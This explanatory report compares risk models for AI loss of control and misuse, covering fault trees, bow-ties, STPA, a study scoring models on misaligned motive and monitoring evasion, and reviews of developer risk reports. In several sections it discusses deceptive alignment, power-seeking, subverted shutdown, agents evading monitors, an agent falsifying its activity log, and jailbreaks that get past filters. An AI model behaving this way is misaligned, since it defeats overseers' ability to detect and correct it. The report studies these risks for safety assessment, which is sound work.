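Analysts of misuse can start from what attackers did before AI could help them, but there is no comparable record of catastrophic losses of control. The published risk models for loss of control therefore rely on expert judgment, laboratory simulations or an analysis of how people and AI systems control each other. The earliest model discussed here borrowed the fault tree from the nuclear field.

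### A fault tree for superintelligence

*A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (Barrett and Baum, 2016) contains a fault tree for one much-discussed scenario. In it, people build a "seed AI" that can improve its own hardware or software, and each version designs a more capable successor until one is far more intelligent than humans in all respects. This superintelligence gains enough advantage to dominate the world, then causes a global catastrophe such as human extinction.

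The catastrophe is the top event. It happens only if the AI gains a decisive advantage and also acts unsafely, and each of these branches requires three conditions:

| Branch | Conditions, all of which must hold |
|---|---|
| The AI gains a decisive advantage | Superintelligence through self-improvement is possible; people create a seed AI; containment fails |
| The AI acts unsafely | People fail to make its goals safe; it does not make its own goals safe; nothing deters it |

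Because AND gates join all six conditions, preventing any one of them prevents the catastrophe. If each condition had a 50 percent chance of holding, given the ones before it, the probability of catastrophe would be about 1.6 percent, and at 90 percent each it would be about 53 percent. Barrett and Baum themselves assigned no probabilities, because many of the inputs were highly uncertain. They meant the tree to show which early signs to monitor and where people could intervene, for example through review boards for risky research.

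The choice between an OR gate and an AND gate can matter as much as the probabilities. Barrett and Baum first write that containment fails if limits on self-improvement fail "or" if containment of the finished superintelligence fails, but then explain that both must fail. The explanation must be right, since either safeguard alone would keep the AI from gaining its advantage. If each safeguard independently had a 50 percent chance of failing, the chance that containment fails would be 75 percent with an OR gate and 25 percent with an AND gate.

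For some of the measures meant to make an AI's goals safe, nobody knew whether one failure would be enough to cause disaster. Barrett and Baum labelled those gates "AND/OR?", which shows uncertainty about the model's structure more openly than most risk models do. They suggested assigning a probability to each type of gate. With the figures above, an analyst who thought the AND gate had a 40 percent chance of being correct would get 0.4 × 25 + 0.6 × 75, or 55 percent.

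The system boundary in this tree covers AI projects, the people who oversee them and the rest of humanity. The closest thing to an initiating event is the creation of a seed AI, but that is a planned step, like starting up a reactor. Whether superintelligence is possible is a fact about the world, not an event. If self-improvement were too fast for people to intervene, every safeguard would have to be in place before it began.

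The tree is now mainly of historical interest. It has no branch for an AI agent that does serious damage without being superintelligent, so it cannot represent the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026.

### A bow-tie with numbers

A bow-tie diagram joins a fault tree to an event tree at one central event. The left side shows causes and the barriers against them, and the right side shows consequences and the barriers that limit them. In June 2026, researchers posted a preprint with a bow-tie whose central event is the loss of human control over advanced AI, and estimated the probability of that event by 2070.

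Their calculation for the left side takes six "threats". For each one, they multiply the probability that it arises by the probability that every barrier fails, then add the results:

P(loss of control) = Σ P(threat) × P(barrier 1 fails) × P(barrier 2 fails) × …

Using only the researchers' central values, the six threats contribute the following:

| Threat | Chance it arises by 2070 | Chance that all its barriers fail | Contribution |
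|---|---|---|---|
| Recursive self-improvement | 15% | 10.8% | 1.6% |
| Power-seeking | 18% | 11.0% | 2.0% |
| Deceptive alignment (an AI only appears to share its developers' goals) | 20% | 13.5% | 2.7% |
| Loss of corrigibility (an AI no longer accepts correction) | 12% | 12.4% | 1.5% |
| Subverted shutdown | 14% | 15.6% | 2.2% |
| Malicious misuse | 10% | 24.8% | 2.5% |

Before rounding, the contributions add up to 12.4 percent. The researchers sampled each input from a range 1,000 times and got a median of 12.8 percent, with a 90 percent interval from 11.3 to 14.4 percent.

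Misuse is the least likely threat but makes the second-largest contribution, because the researchers gave it two barriers and each of the others three. A third barrier that failed half the time would cut misuse's contribution from 2.5 to about 1.2 percent. The result therefore depends on how many barriers the researchers thought of for each threat.

The interval is far too narrow given how little anyone knows about AI in 2070. This is because each simulation draws every input independently, so high values for some inputs tend to cancel low values for others. But experts who are too optimistic about one barrier may well be too optimistic about the others. The total would be about 30 percent if every input on the left side were at the top of its range, and about 4 percent if every one were at the bottom.

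The researchers also assume that barriers fail independently, which matters even more. Deceptive alignment has three barriers: training the AI to accept correction, monitoring and inspecting it, and general alignment techniques. An AI that hid its goals well might defeat all three, which nuclear risk analysts would call a common-cause failure. In the extreme case, where the most reliable barrier against each threat fails only when all the others do, the total would rise from 12.4 to about 38 percent, even though each barrier's own failure rate would be unchanged.

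The failure rates have little evidence behind them. The researchers drew on books, surveys and reports, and they note that they inferred many of the rates because they found no direct figure. They set the failure rate for containing an AI in a sandbox at 60 percent, based partly on informal role-playing games in which one person, acting as the AI, tried to persuade another to release it.

The bow-tie may also count safeguards twice. The researchers inferred an 18 percent chance of power-seeking partly from a survey in which the median expert put the risk of extinction at 5 percent. Those experts had presumably already allowed for efforts to prevent a disaster, and the bow-tie then reduces the figure again for the same kinds of effort. The researchers are encouraged that their total agrees with expert estimates, but this agreement is weak confirmation because such estimates were among the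 inputs.

When the researchers varied groups of inputs one at a time, the starting probabilities of the threats affected the total most. The total was 8.2 percent with all six set low and 17.9 percent with all six set high. Alignment techniques, the most influential group of barriers, moved it by only about a tenth either way. Shutdown mechanisms and access controls each appear under only one threat, so their smaller effect on the total is not evidence that they matter little.

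The right side of the bow-tie has six consequences, from the collapse of infrastructure to human extinction, each with a severity from 7 to 10. The researchers report an expected severity of 1.85 out of 10, a figure that includes the 12.8 percent chance of losing control as a multiplier. They nevertheless interpret it as the average outcome once control is lost, and conclude that safeguards would catch most of the harm. Without the 12.8 percent multiplier, the central values add up to about 14, which exceeds the scale's maximum because several consequences can occur together. The reported score is low mostly because control may never be lost, so it doesn't measure how severe the outcome would be if it were.

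### Which threats could begin a sequence

None of the six threats is clearly an initiating event as the nuclear field uses the term. Power-seeking and deceptive alignment are tendencies that an AI may have for months before it acts on them, so they are standing conditions, like other latent misalignment. Recursive self-improvement is a process that is part of normal operation if a developer plans it. If it begins without permission, its start could be an initiating event.

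Malicious misuse starts with an attempt, which corresponds to a hazard event. It is an odd cause of loss of control, because the AI may be following the attacker's instructions exactly.

The remaining two threats come later in the sequence. Loss of corrigibility is an intermediate state, because an AI that no longer accepts correction is already at least partly out of control. The researchers also list the permanent lock-in of an AI's values among the consequences, so nearly the same condition appears on both sides of the central event.

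Subverted shutdown is the failure of a safeguard. Two of its three barriers, a hardware failsafe and redundant kill switches, are also ways of shutting an AI down. If the 14 percent already covers the failure of such mechanisms, the bow-tie counts them twice. Removing those two barriers would raise the contribution from 2.2 to 5.6 percent.

The calculation treats the threats as mutually exclusive, which is implausible because an AI that deceives its developers and seeks power would also have a reason to resist shutdown. An analyst could repair the model by using an unauthorised action as the initiating event. The AI's tendencies would then affect how often such actions occur, shutdown would be a branch, and lasting loss of control would be the end state.

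### Motive, capability and evasion

Researchers can test some of these tendencies in existing models. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control*, adapt a theory from criminology, that harmful conduct requires a motive, an ability and weak control. They give each AI model a score:

loss-of-control score = misaligned motive × harm-enabling capability × monitoring evasion

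The researchers multiply the scores for the three factors, so a model with scores of 0.3, 0.7 and 0.5 would get 0.105 overall. They multiply because they treat all three factors as necessary, so a model with no capability for harm would score zero whatever its motives. They divide the factors into 13 aspects, such as self-preservation, skill at cyberattacks and deception, and measure them with 29 sets of tasks.

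To test whether the score predicts anything, the researchers put 13 models through 400 simulated cases in contained environments. In each case, an agent had an opportunity to pursue a harmful objective over many steps. They counted a failure only if the agent achieved the objective and another AI model reviewing the finished run did not detect it.

Across the 13 models, the correlation between the score and the average failure rate was 0.84, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship. With only 13 models, the 95 percent interval for a correlation of this size runs from about 0.54 to 0.95, and five of the models are from Alibaba's Qwen family. For individual models in individual scenarios, the correlation fell to 0.57. The design of the scenarios also made prediction easier, because the researchers built each one by combining one aspect of every factor that the score measures. A harder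 test would use scenarios designed by people who had never seen the list of factors.

The overall scores ranged from 0.06 to 0.17 and are not probabilities of losing control. Capability alone is a poor guide to how the models rank. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro were similarly capable, but GPT-5.2 failed much less often. Most models recognised their situation well (average score 0.71), but far fewer actively interfered with the controls (average 0.21). Letting Qwen models reason at length before answering raised their scores for misaligned motives by 18 to 33 percent.

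The breakdown into factors also helped the researchers decide what to fix. They retrained one Qwen model on only its worst motives, which cut its average failure rate from 32 to 25 percent. Retraining it on all five motives reduced the rate equally but lowered its general test scores more. Telling the monitor which weaknesses to look for lowered the failure rate further, to 22 percent.

As with the sandbox tests of Claude models, the main gap for a risk model is exposure, because neither the score nor the failure rate shows how many comparable situations arise in a year of ordinary use. The end state also leaves out damage that the monitor notices only after the agent has done it. That may be acceptable for a corrupted file that engineers can restore, but not for irreversible harm.

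### Starting from losses instead of events

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) needs no initiating event. It treats safety as a problem of control: people and machines give instructions, receive feedback and try to keep a process within safe limits. The analysis has four steps:

1. List the losses that nobody should accept, and the states of the system that could lead to them.
2. Draw the control structure, showing who or what controls each part and what feedback comes back.
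3. For each control action, look for circumstances in which it would be unsafe.
4. Work out why that might happen.

In STPA, a "hazard" is a system state that leads to a loss under worst-case conditions. This is closer to an intermediate state than to a dangerous capability or a radioactive core, so "hazardous state" is the clearer term here.

A control action, such as an engineer's command to stop an agent, can be unsafe in four ways. The engineer may not give the command when it is needed, or may give it when it is not, for example halfway through a repair, leaving a database broken. The command may come too late. It may also last for the wrong length of time, as when someone suspends an agent and restarts it before finding the fault. Steve Barrett and colleagues (not the Anthony Barrett of the 2016 fault tree) expect timing and duration to be especially difficult, because AI can act much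 faster than the people controlling it.

One study examined a simple control loop in which people supervise a system containing AI, and produced a table of possible causes of loss of control for analysts to use as prompts. Its test case was an imagined intelligence agency whose AI agents monitor chats for bomb threats. Many of the causes it lists are organisational. Managers may know that they should shut a system down but be unwilling to because the organisation depends on it. They may also relax a rule after a period in which only luck prevented accidents.

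Carlucci and colleagues applied STPA to the coding agent in their generic AI company. They list six losses from the developer's point of view and concentrate on two of them, the loss of intellectual property and the loss of human control over the company's infrastructure or code. They identify eight hazardous states, one of which is that the safeguards do not match the capabilities of the model in use.

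In that state, one unsafe control action is a stop command that the oversight team issues after the agent has produced something dangerous. This can happen even when the stop mechanism works, because the team may have received the warning late, or may have recognised the danger in time and then waited for approval.

The researchers also checked developers' published safety frameworks for missing parts of the control structure and found about 50 gaps and inconsistencies. The documents describe the power to pause or restrict a system without identifying who holds it, and they name someone who can expand a deployment but nobody who can reduce it. Companies may have such people without disclosing them, but an outside analyst should still hesitate to credit a stop command as a safeguard when no one is identified as having the authority to issue it.

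| Work | Boundary | What starts the sequence | Safeguards | End state | Source of numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barrett and Baum | AI projects and the rest of the world | Creation of a seed AI | Containment, safe goals, deterrence | Global catastrophe | No numbers |
| June 2026 bow-tie | The world until 2070 | Six threats of different kinds | Barriers before and after control is lost | Loss of control, then six consequences | Judgments based on books, surveys and reports |
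| Huang and colleagues | An agent, its test environment and a monitor | The start of a test case | Review of the finished run | Harmful objective achieved and not noticed | Tests of 13 models |
| Barrett and colleagues | One control loop around a system containing AI | No event needed | Control actions and feedback | Losses that the analyst selects | No numbers |
| Carlucci and colleagues | The developer's organisation | No event needed | Code review, monitoring, restricted access, stop commands | Six losses to the developer | No numbers |

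### The case against trees

Both STPA studies doubt that trees suit loss of control. Combined, their argument has five premises:

1. Trees trace an accident to the failure of individual parts.
2. Accidents can happen when no part has failed.
3. An AI system and its safeguards affect each other.
4. AI systems can learn, adapt and gain capabilities, whereas older methods work best for systems that do not.
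5. A gradual loss of control may have no identifiable triggering event.

They conclude that trees will miss important routes to loss of control.

The second premise is correct, and timing is the easiest way to see it. A stop command works only if:

time to detect + time to decide < time until the harm is irreversible

Suppose a monitor reviews an agent's work within 30 minutes, as intended, and the staff decide within 15 minutes, as their procedure allows. If the agent can do irreversible damage in 20 minutes, their command can come too late even though both kept to their limits. Testing each part separately would find nothing wrong. Carlucci and colleagues question whether a 30-minute monitoring delay is adequate for an agent that works quickly.

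For the third premise, their evidence comes from a related method, the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM), which looks at how ordinary variations in people's work can combine. They describe four patterns:

- One set of company policies governs the agent's permissions, code review and monitoring, so small exceptions can weaken all of them together.
- A new model can arrive overnight while the monitoring is still calibrated to the old one.
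- Code written by the agent gradually becomes the standard against which people and tests judge its later code.
- Reviewers read the agent's explanation along with its code, so they tend to check whether the code matches the explanation instead of judging it independently.

Suppose code review and monitoring each miss 1 problem in 10. If their misses are independent, 1 problem in 100 gets past both. If exceptions accumulate until each misses 1 in 5, 1 in 25 gets past both, even though nobody has switched off either safeguard. Trees can represent this only if the analyst already knows that the two safeguards have weakened together. Carlucci and colleagues worked from public documents and have not confirmed that any of these patterns occurs in practice.

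The fourth premise counts against fixed probabilities, which can be out of date as soon as a developer replaces the model. It is less clear that the alternatives do better. Carlucci and colleagues note that FRAM assumes people and systems are doing their best under imperfect conditions, so it would not suit an agent that deliberately worked against its controls. Barrett and colleagues leave open whether their framework could apply to AI that surpasses human abilities generally. They point out that people already use STPA where a weaker intelligence controls a stronger one, such as a chief executive managing thousands of employees, but acknowledge that AI may differ in its speed and how widely it can deceive.

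The fifth premise holds for gradual losses of control, which a tree represents badly. For sudden losses, Barrett and colleagues cite a useful warning from Nancy Leveson, who developed the theory behind STPA. Organisations often let their controls deteriorate for years until some event exposes several weaknesses at once. Investigators who then concentrate on preventing that event leave the weaknesses in place. An analyst who spends too much effort listing initiating events could make the same mistake.

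The first premise is the weakest. A branch in a tree can represent anything with a probability, including "the stop command comes too late", even if no part has broken. However, trees do not reliably bring such conditions to the analyst's attention, and the NRC itself warns that fault trees can hide harmful interactions between working parts. The argument therefore supports using STPA to find scenarios, but not giving up trees for estimating how often those scenarios occur.

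### From a control problem to a frequency

STPA does not produce frequencies. Carlucci and colleagues don't rank their findings, because ranking would require data on incidents, monitoring and code review that developers don't publish. They think estimates from public documents would give a false impression of precision. That is reasonable for outside researchers, but a developer with dozens of possible problems still has to decide which to fix first.

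A developer could turn the late stop command into a small event tree. The initiating event is an unauthorised action that will cause lasting damage unless someone stops the agent. Suppose this happens 20 times a year, the alert comes too late 30 percent of the time, and after a timely alert the staff take too long to decide 10 percent of the time:

| Option | Chance the agent is not stopped in time | Damaging cases per year |
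|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.37 | 7.4 |
| Give someone on duty the authority to stop agents, which removes the delay in deciding | 0.3 | 6.0 |
| Halve the share of late alerts | 0.15 + 0.85 × 0.1 = 0.235 | 4.7 |

STPA identifies the two reasons for delay, and the tree shows that faster alerts would prevent about twice as many damaging cases as quicker decisions. The developer could then compare the costs, but would have to update the figures when a new model arrived or the workload changed. The tree would still leave out slow changes such as reviewers' growing trust in the agent.

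Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge that two teams using the method could draw different control structures for the same company and reach different lists of scenarios. They used a language model to generate candidate loss scenarios, which may have influenced what they considered. Barrett and colleagues accept that no technique, including theirs, can guarantee a complete list.

### An outside test of a developer's claim

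Developers have operating data that outside researchers lack. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic used its own evidence to argue that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. The report covers Mythos 5 and an unreleased model that was slightly more capable overall. It considers eight routes to harm, including undermining safety research, operating outside the company's control and interfering with government decisions.

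The argument resembles the product of factors. Anthropic assesses known misalignment, unknown pervasive misalignment and unknown context-dependent misalignment. For each, it considers in outline how likely the misalignment is, how much harm it could cause and whether safeguards would stop that harm. It uses ratings such as "low" and "somewhat likely" instead of numbers. It makes separate claims about deliberately engineered misalignment and about whether its list of routes is sufficient.

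Much of the case depends on the claim that the models are unlikely to be able to misbehave unnoticed. If that is true, the fact that no one has observed severe misalignment is good evidence that there is none. Suppose an assessor starts with a 10 percent chance that a model is severely misaligned, and the company's checks find nothing. If the checks would catch severe misalignment 90 percent of the time, the chance falls to about 1 percent. If they would catch it only 30 percent of the time, it falls to about 7 percent.

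METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) also concluded, as a best guess, that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to the safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Based on examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

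Because the risk is expressed as a product, a reviewer can doubt most of the argument and still accept its conclusion. If the factors are probabilities, their product can't exceed the smallest of them. A model that almost certainly can't carry out a catastrophic plan therefore poses little risk of doing so, even if nobody knows its motives or how well the monitoring works. This reasoning supports a low rating for the models Anthropic assessed, but it gives little reason to expect the same rating for a more capable successor with the same safeguards.

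Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they tested the company's reasoning more than its facts. Anthropic could veto or redact the review, but it redacted nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

Anthropic's wording has also changed. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) rated the risk from the company's models in the summer of 2025 as "very low, but not fully negligible". A year later, the rating was "low". Anthropic may think the risk has grown, but without numbers a reader can't tell by how much, or whether the two reports use the words in the same way.

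Comparing developers is harder still. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot assessment of rogue deployments, meaning AI agents operating inside a company without its authorisation. A rogue deployment is a more specific end state than loss of control, and several companies could report on it. To estimate how often it occurs, an assessor would need figures such as the share of agents' work that is monitored, the time between an alert and a response, and the number of exceptions to access rules. Carlucci and colleagues recommend that developers give such data to auditors in confidence and publish only summaries, because the details could help an attacker.

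## How the modelling choices change the result

The published risk models differ in their system boundaries, initiating events and end states, so their results are often answers to different questions. The table compares eleven of the models. One, *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025), applies the same control-based method as Carlucci and colleagues. It avoids the word "accident" so that its terms also cover deliberate misuse.

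| Model | Boundary | What starts a sequence | End state | Unit | Source of numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Murray and colleagues, nine cyber models | Attackers and targets | An attempted attack | Financial loss | US dollars per year | Incident data, benchmarks, human and simulated experts |
| Jackson and colleagues, threshold network | AI capabilities, attackers and defences | No single event | A risk threshold is crossed | Probability | Expert estimates, updated with data |
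| Righetti | Possible attackers and the public | A lone attacker's attempt | Epidemic | Change in probability | A hypothetical test result and judgment |
| Clymer and colleagues | An AI assistant and people who try to misuse it | An attempt to misuse it | Misuse that the safeguards do not deter | Remaining risk | Red-team tests and a mathematical model |
| Wisakanto and colleagues | An AI system and the world it affects | Chosen for each scenario | Harm in one of six severity bands | Risk level from 0 to 9 | Assessors' judgments, in bands |
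| Barrett and Baum | AI projects and the rest of the world | Creation of a seed AI | Global catastrophe | None | None |
| June 2026 bow-tie | The world until 2070 | Six threats | Loss of control, then six consequences | Probability by 2070 | Judgments based on books, surveys and reports |
| Huang and colleagues | An agent, its test environment and a monitor | The start of a test case | Harmful objective achieved and not noticed | Share of test cases | Tests of 13 AI models |
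| Barrett and colleagues | One control loop | No event needed | Losses that the analyst selects | None | None |
| Carlucci and colleagues | The developer's organisation | No event needed | Six losses to the developer | None | None |
| *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* | Control loops around an AI system | No event needed | Losses to the affected parties | None | None |

Comparisons are safest within a single study. Murray and colleagues' nine risk models use the same system boundary and unit, so a reader can compare ransomware with espionage. Huang and colleagues tested all 13 AI models on the same cases.

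The two cyber approaches could be compared if someone defined "intolerable". For example, if a regulator defined it as expected damage above $1 billion a year, both methods could estimate the probability of exceeding that threshold.

The bow-tie's result is harder to convert to a yearly rate. A 12.8 percent chance of losing control by 2070 is equivalent to about 0.3 percent a year over 44 years, but only if the yearly risk stays constant, which is unlikely while AI keeps changing. A yearly rate also assumes that loss of control happens at a particular time, but *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) warns that it can be a "creeping problem". The same paper found no common definition of loss of control, either in writing on AI or in defence, aviation and nuclear power.

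The three control-based studies give no figures, but a reader can compare their lists of scenarios, which depend on whose losses are included. The six losses that Carlucci and colleagues consider include damage to the developer's reputation and revenue, which a study of harm to the public would leave out.

### One scenario with several answers

The effect of each choice is easier to see when everything else stays fixed. Suppose people make 1,000 attempts a year to use a developer's AI model in a cyberattack. The safeguards fail 1 percent of the time, 2 percent of the attacks that get past them succeed, and 5 percent of the successful attacks do enough damage to pass a threshold for severe harm. (All the numbers in this scenario and its variations are invented.)

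| End state | Calculation | Frequency per year |
|---|---|---|
| Someone bypasses the safeguards | 1,000 × 0.01 | 10 |
| An attack succeeds | 1,000 × 0.01 × 0.02 | 0.2 |
| Severe harm occurs | 1,000 × 0.01 × 0.02 × 0.05 | 0.01 |

The same system therefore has ten failures a year or one in a century, depending on the end state. Bypasses are the better end state for a developer that wants to check its estimate. If the true rate is 10 a year and the developer detects every bypass, the yearly count will usually fall between 5 and 16, so a count of 40 would show within a year that something was wrong. Checking the figure for severe harm could take centuries. But the public can learn little about the danger from the bypass figure, because nearly all bypasses in this example lead to nothing serious.

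### Attackers who move to another model

The safeguards block 990 of the 1,000 attempts. Those attempts end safely if the analyst draws the boundary around the developer's product. An analyst who draws it around society also has to ask what the blocked attackers do next.

Suppose half of them turn to another AI model that has no safeguards, and succeed there 2 percent of the time. These 495 attempts lead to severe harm 495 × 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.495 times a year. The developer's figure of 0.01 is still correct for its own model, but adding the two gives a total of about 0.5 a year, or once every two years.

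The choice of boundary also changes how effective the safeguards seem. Without them, all 1,000 attempts would get through and cause severe harm about once a year. The safeguards reduce harm through the developer's model by 99 percent, but harm to society by only about half.

A decision about whether to release the model also needs an estimate of how much the release would increase severe harm. If the developer had never released the model and half of the 1,000 attackers had used the unprotected one instead, severe harm would occur 0.5 times a year. Releasing the model raises the total to 0.505. This increase of 0.005 is half the developer's own figure of 0.01, because half of the attackers who got past its safeguards would have attacked with the other model anyway.

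These results depend heavily on how many blocked attackers move elsewhere. The total for society is 0.01 a year if none do and 1 if all do. Murray and colleagues assume that attackers have full access to AI, which corresponds to the higher figure, where the developer's filters make no difference. The developer can't tell from its own logs how many attackers move, because the logs stop when an attacker leaves. The unprotected model they move to may also be less capable. If attackers succeeded with it only 0.5 percent of the time and half of those blocked moved to it, the total would be about 0.13.

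### When one factor affects another

Multiplying the factors is valid if each probability is conditional on the steps before it. The 2 percent in the scenario must therefore be the success rate among attackers who have got past the safeguards. If the safeguards mostly stop weaker attackers, an analyst who uses the success rate for attackers in general will underestimate the risk.

The following mixture of attackers has the same average rates as before:

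| Attackers | Attempts per year | Get past the safeguards | Success rate once past | Successful attacks per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled | 100 | 9 | 11% | 0.99 |
| Less skilled | 900 | 1 | 1% | 0.01 |
| All | 1,000 | 10 | 10% | 1 |

The safeguards still fail 1 percent of the time, and the average success rate is still 2 percent, because 20 of the 1,000 attempts would have succeeded if all had got through. But nine of the ten attempts that do get through come from skilled attackers, and those ten succeed 10 percent of the time. Severe harm therefore occurs 0.05 times a year, five times the original estimate.

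In Murray and colleagues' method, an analyst can represent this by adding attacker skill to the network as a common cause of success at several stages. The researchers expect better odds of success to attract more attackers, but they do not model this effect. If the higher success rate in the example doubled the number of attempts, the frequency of severe harm would rise again, to 0.1 a year.

Uncertainty about AI's abilities can connect steps in the same way. In the workshop paper, Jackson and colleagues note that an AI model that is good at creating malware is probably also good at helping it evade detection. For a three-step attack, an analyst might think AI gives attackers either a 10 percent or a 50 percent chance of success at each step, with both equally likely. The average for each step is 30 percent, and multiplying the averages gives 2.7 percent for the whole attack. But if the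 AI is either weak at all three steps or strong at all three, the correct average is (0.1³ + 0.5³) ÷ 2, or 6.3 percent.

Touzet and colleagues list such dependencies, along with the lack of historical data, among the main obstacles to quantifying AI risk. In the example, the total would be wrong by more than half even if the 30 percent average were exactly right for each step, so better data on individual steps would not be enough.

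### Common causes in nuclear plants

Nuclear analysts deal with dependence mainly when a plant has several copies of the same equipment. If one cause could disable several components at once, such as the emergency diesel generators, analysts put them in what the NRC glossary calls a common cause component group.

The simplest way to model such a group is the beta-factor. Beta (β) is the share of a component's failures that come from a cause it shares with the rest of the group. If two generators each fail to start with probability Q, then:

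P(both fail) = βQ + ((1 − β)Q)²

The left-hand term covers shared causes, and the right-hand term covers two separate failures that coincide. If Q is 1 in 100 and β is 5 percent, the result is 0.0005 + 0.0095², or about 6 in 10,000, which is six times the 1 in 10,000 for independent generators. Adding a third identical generator reduces the probability only to about 5 in 10,000, because a shared cause disables all three. If failures were independent, the third generator would reduce it to 1 in a million.

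The beta-factor model assumes that a shared cause always disables the whole group. Risk models for commercial plants now mostly use finer methods, according to *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). One of these, the alpha-factor model, uses the share of failure events that disable exactly one component, exactly two, and so on. For example, if 95 of 100 failure events in groups of three generators stopped one generator, 3 stopped two and 2 stopped all three, the alpha factors would be 0.95, 0.03 and 0.02.

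These shares vary with the cause and the equipment. Ma and colleagues estimate that, for one type of failure in pairs of motor-driven pumps, about 1.1 percent of all events disable both pumps. The share is 3.5 percent for environmental causes, which include debris and extreme temperatures. Their starting values, used before they account for data on specific equipment, are two to three times higher than the general ones for strainers, which filter water, and 40 to 70 percent lower for pumps and generators. An analyst therefore has no good reason to borrow a beta-factor for AI filters from diesel generators.

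Data are becoming scarce even for reactors. The NRC's database has 164 common-cause events from 1997 to 2001, but only 13 from 2017 to 2020. Ma and colleagues think estimating the factors may eventually require a new method.

### One weakness in several AI safeguards

In the worked scenario, the 1 percent failure rate could come from two filters that each miss 10 percent of attacks independently. But the developer may have trained both on the same examples of dangerous requests, so an unfamiliar phrasing could get past both. If the filters share a fifth of their misses, the beta-factor formula gives a combined failure rate of 0.2 × 0.1 + (0.8 × 0.1)² = 0.0264. The safeguards then fail about 26 times a year instead of 10, and the frequency of severe harm rises in proportion, from 0.01 to 0.026 a year.

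A developer can measure this overlap more easily than a plant operator can, by running 10,000 test attacks against each filter separately and counting how many get past both. About 100 would get past both if the filters were independent, compared with 264 for the filters in the example. However, the test covers only attacks that someone has thought of, and new techniques are the most likely to get past both filters.

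A single cause can make several safeguards fail in different ways. In the NRC glossary's example, faulty bearings might keep one diesel generator from starting and cause another to stop while running. Similarly, an AI agent that falsified its activity log could prevent an automatic monitor from raising an alert and lead a human reviewer to approve its work. An analyst who looked only for similar safeguards might treat those two failures as unrelated.

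Some dependencies belong in the structure of the risk model, without a beta-factor. Writing about digital control systems at nuclear plants, Ma and colleagues distinguish redundant software that fails for one shared reason from a single digital failure that disables several pieces of equipment. They recommend modelling the single failure explicitly. For instance, if two AI filters run on one server, the fault tree should include the server, because its failure stops both filters.

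A shared weakness may also last for only part of the year. Suppose someone publishes a jailbreak that defeats every safeguard, and the developer takes two weeks to fix it. If attempts are spread evenly over the year, about 38 of the 1,000 fall in those two weeks and all get through, while about 10 get through in the other 50 weeks. The yearly total is 48 bypasses, although a test during those 50 weeks would find a failure rate of about 1 percent. The total would be higher if news of the jailbreak attracted more attackers.

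### Attackers who try again

The 1,000 attempts could come from 1,000 people who each try once, or from 50 people who each try 20 times. If each attempt independently has a 1 percent chance of success, both cases produce an average of 10 bypasses. In the second case, each person has an 18 percent chance of succeeding at least once, so on average about nine of the 50 do.

People who keep trying usually learn something. Suppose the chance of getting through rises by one percentage point per try, from 1 percent on the first to 20 percent on the twentieth, and people stop once they succeed. About 90 percent of them get through, or 45 of the 50. With the original figures for the later steps, severe harm then occurs about 0.045 times a year, compared with 0.009 for nine people who each get through and attack once. A tester who tried each method only once would measure a 1 percent failure rate and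 miss the increase over repeated tries.

When attackers persist, an estimate per person is therefore more useful than one per attempt. The developer can also act on it by closing accounts after a few blocked requests. This would prevent most of the later attempts, but would work less well against someone who can easily open new accounts.

Repetition can also make the total number of bypasses overstate the risk. If one person has a method that always gets past the developer's safeguards and uses it in 20 attacks on the same target, the developer records 20 bypasses. These are not independent chances of severe harm, because whatever stops the first attack at the target may well stop the rest.

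### How much dependence to model

A model with n factors has n(n − 1) ÷ 2 pairs that might be correlated, so the four factors in the worked scenario form six pairs. In their September 2026 paper on a workshop with 22 experts, Jackson and colleagues point out that five factors form ten pairs and ten factors form 45. Most current AI risk models assume that the factors are independent, an assumption that Jackson and colleagues call "rarely justified".

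Estimating every correlation is an impractical remedy because each estimate is itself uncertain, and according to the paper, the added uncertainty can defeat the purpose of including the correlations. Jackson and colleagues see this as a strong reason to keep the number of factors small. Participants also doubted that more detailed models were worthwhile with such poor data.

A reasonable compromise is to model only the dependencies that could change a decision. An analyst can calculate the result treating the factors as independent, then recalculate it with the strongest plausible link between one pair. If a developer would release its product at 0.01 severe harms a year but not at 0.05, it needs to know how skilled the attackers who get past its safeguards are. The analyst can probably leave out a link that only moves the result from 0.01 to 0.012.

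The workshop's participants also did not agree on which structure suits which kind of AI risk. The candidates include fault trees, event trees, Bayesian networks and influence diagrams, which add decisions to a network of uncertain quantities. When two groups model the same scenario with different structures, their results are hard to compare.

Using several models at once had more support. Jackson and colleagues compare this with weather forecasting, where forecasters combine models and give more weight to those with a better record. AI risk models have almost no record on which to base such weights, but the paper argues that they can still be useful if they show the same safeguard should be improved first, even if they produce different estimates of the total risk.

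Agreement of that kind is reassuring only if the models differ in the choices that matter. In the worked scenario, the developer could halve the failure rate of its filters, or help likely targets improve their security so that half as many attacks succeed. If the boundary is drawn around the developer's product, both options reduce severe harm from 0.01 to 0.005 a year. If it is drawn around society, and half of the blocked attackers move elsewhere, better filters reduce the total from 0.505 to 0.5025, while better security at the targets reduces it to 0.2525. Ten models that all used the developer's boundary would therefore show the two options as equally good, even though better security reduces the total harm to society by about a hundred times as much.

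### What to publish with a risk figure

Readers can't check a headline figure such as "0.01 a year" without knowing the modelling choices behind it. The right-hand column shows how a modeller could state those choices for the worked scenario, again with invented details.

| What to state | Example |
|---|---|
| Boundary | One developer's AI model and its filters; attackers who move to other models are excluded |
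| Initiating event | Each attempt to use the model in a cyberattack, including repeated attempts by one person |
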